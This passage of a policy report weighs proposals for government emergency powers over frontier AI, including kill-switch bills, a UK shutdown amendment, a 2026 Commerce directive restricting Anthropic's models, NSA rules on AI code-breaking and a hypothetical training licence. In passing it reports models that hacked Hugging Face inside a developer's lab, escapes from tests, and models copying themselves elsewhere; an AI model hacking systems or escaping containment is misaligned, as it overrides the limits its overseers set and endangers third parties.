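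Delaying a release also doesn't protect against a model that is dangerous inside its developer's laboratory, as the models that hacked Hugging Face were. Governments need inspectors and rules in place beforehand to deal with that danger. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue for this in a paper on what they call radical optionality, which they discuss in Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build the capacity to govern advanced AI now, while its abilities and risks are still deeply uncertain. According to LawAI, the research group where both work, their argument assumes that building this capacity will take years. Much of the work, such as hiring testers and drafting laws, needs no exception.

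### Whether criteria make bad powers respectable

Some civil libertarians object that once a government has a list of conditions for using a terrible power, it will find that the conditions apply. Israel's experience supports them. In 1987 an official commission allowed interrogators to use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" on terrorism suspects, under secret guidelines. Human rights groups reported that the methods became routine. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use them.

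The best answer is to prohibit some powers whatever the estimates of p and H, as the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does with torture. For dangerous technologies, the prohibited powers should at least include detention without trial, secret laws, and punishment for an idea that nobody has communicated.

The objection is weaker for milder powers, because governments have used them without any criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In another paper, ARI called the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". When criteria are published, a company can at least say which one the government has failed to meet.

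A list of criteria is nearly useless if the agency that wants the power decides whether they are met, as happens with patent secrecy orders. A reviewer that never refuses a request would be a warning sign, though the record would look the same if the agency brought only strong cases.

### Published proposals for AI emergency powers

Several recent proposals would give governments emergency powers over AI. Most assume a power and define when officials may use it, which is a narrower question than whether the power should exist.

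The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing. A company that defied an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day.

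The bill does well on legislative authority and on narrowness, since it affects few companies and concerns running systems instead of research. It is weak on independent review at the decision stage, because all three officials serve the president. Accounts of the trigger also differ. Lieu's office refers to systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware describes a power that applies when a deployed model causes it. The first reading lets officials act early but on a forecast, and the second could make them wait until the harm has occurred. If "deployed" means released to customers, the power would also not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test, although TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill.

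In Britain, an amendment to a cyber security bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would let ministers shut down AI systems, or whole data centres, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly describes the threshold as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. This power covers much more than the American one, because a data centre that runs a dangerous model may also hold a hospital's records.

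Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something closer to a set of criteria a few days before the government restricted his company's models. Rozenshtein quotes his view that the government should be able to block a model judged unacceptably risky in a "third-party assessment", with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". This would require outside evidence and some kind of procedural check. Amodei has an obvious interest in that check, but his proposal would also let the government block his own products.

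The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), relies on licensed outside reviewers to assess whether the largest developers' safety plans and risk monitoring are adequate. Such review is close to ordinary regulation, and if officials later had to justify an emergency order, they could use the reviewers' findings.

China is extending its general emergency system to AI. The system's four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests carrying out the first two through pre-release tests and safety measures planned in advance for each level of danger. China's courts aren't independent enough for its system to be a model of review, but planning the measures in advance is a good idea anywhere and would have avoided the 90-minute deadline in June.

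### Three AI cases

The last column of the next table covers a hypothetical licence that Congress would require for any training run above 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in the abandoned Biden rule. A run of that size would take roughly 200,000 H100 chips two months. The licensing agency would have to publish its standards and decide each application within 60 days, and the developer could challenge a refusal before a judge with access to secret evidence. Nobody would need permission to publish research. The law would lapse after three years.

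| Criterion | Directive of 12 June 2026 | NSA's proposed rules | Hypothetical training licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific harm, testable evidence | Not met; the letter did not state the danger | Partly met; Britain has confirmed the discovery, but the methods are secret | Partly met; companies have admitted escapes, but catastrophe is a forecast |
| Harm beyond repair | Partly met; Anthropic could cut off access, but not undo an attack | Met for messages that spies have already copied | Met if a model escapes for good or a thief copies it |
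| Restriction works | Probably not met | Doubtful beyond a few months | Uncertain; chips are a good chokepoint, but the law stops at the border |
| No greater loss to defence | Not met | Depends on the rule | Probably met, if defensive models get licences promptly |
| Narrowest object | Not met | Not met, except perhaps for the first look | Mostly met |
| Legislative authority | Disputed | Unknown | Met |
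| Independent review | Not met | Unknown | Met |
| Automatic expiry | Not met | Unknown | Met |

The directive does badly on these criteria even though it lasted only 18 days. Nobody knew at the time that it would be short, and it ended because Lutnick chose to end it. Harvard Law Review notes that the public read his letter only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic maintained that the government had already known of the flaws the jailbreak exposed, and an independent tester could have checked within days whether other public models found them too. It remains unknown, however, whether the government had evidence of anything worse.

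On effectiveness, the directive may have helped Anthropic's rivals more than it hindered attackers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that a Japanese company soon advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The loss to defenders is easier to establish, because organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their software also lost access. Two weeks later, Lutnick himself restored it to more than 100 of them.

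Mayer Brown suggests a narrower option, in which the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a temporary category of its export list. The control would apply to every developer whose model had those features. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* likewise called for public guidance on the threat, the steps that would end it, and whether other models had the same weakness. The bill on remote access, which casts doubt on the department's authority, had already passed the House in January. A ten-day hold under a published rule, with a judge involved, might well have met most of the criteria.

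The NSA's proposals are harder to judge because the agency has shown them only to the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, which carries the Reuters report, describes no legal basis, and Reuters could not establish how widely the rules would apply. It isn't clear, for example, whether they would cover a university mathematician who uses a commercial model. "Unknown" in the table could change to "met" if Congress passed a statute that required court review and set a deadline.

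The harm, at least, is serious. If spies have stored a message, replacing the cipher later does not protect it. But this is a reason to find weak ciphers quickly, and requiring clearances would leave fewer people looking. Castro argues that limits on research could leave Americans more exposed. In early December, Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption after the government and the companies announced the weakness, which supports his argument. The NSA can reply that it did not object to that announcement and that it wants to control working attacks. In that case, it should ask for that control and let the research continue.

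Limits on commercial users may add little, because Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. The first look is the most defensible of the three ideas, provided that the NSA isn't the only agency that gets it. The government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell manufacturers about software flaws its agencies discover. Departments responsible for commerce and for defending networks take part in those decisions. A similar rule for cryptography could give these departments each finding when the NSA gets it and set a date for disclosure. However, the NSA runs the secretariat of the existing process, and much of its work is secret, so the new process would need an outside reviewer.

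The training licence is a hypothetical example written to meet the procedural criteria, so it shows very little about whether a real bill would meet them. Its published standards and right to challenge a refusal would also make it more like aircraft certification than nuclear secrecy, so it might be strict regulation rather than an exception.

Requiring permission to train a model is difficult in practice because officials would have to decide before anyone can test what the model will be able to do. They could still inspect the developer's security and its plans for containing the model. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from nuclear regulation, which requires permission both to build a reactor and to operate it, as well as features that prevent accidents. The AI equivalents would include cutting the computers off from outside networks and stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere. These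 measures might not contain the strongest models, since some company insiders doubt that anything can.

An American licence also wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, so its effect depends partly on export controls and on agreements that don't exist. The threshold would become outdated too. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today will take about 4 × 10^25 when the law expires. Congress would then have to choose between licensing many more companies and letting the law lapse, with three years of refusals and accidents to examine.
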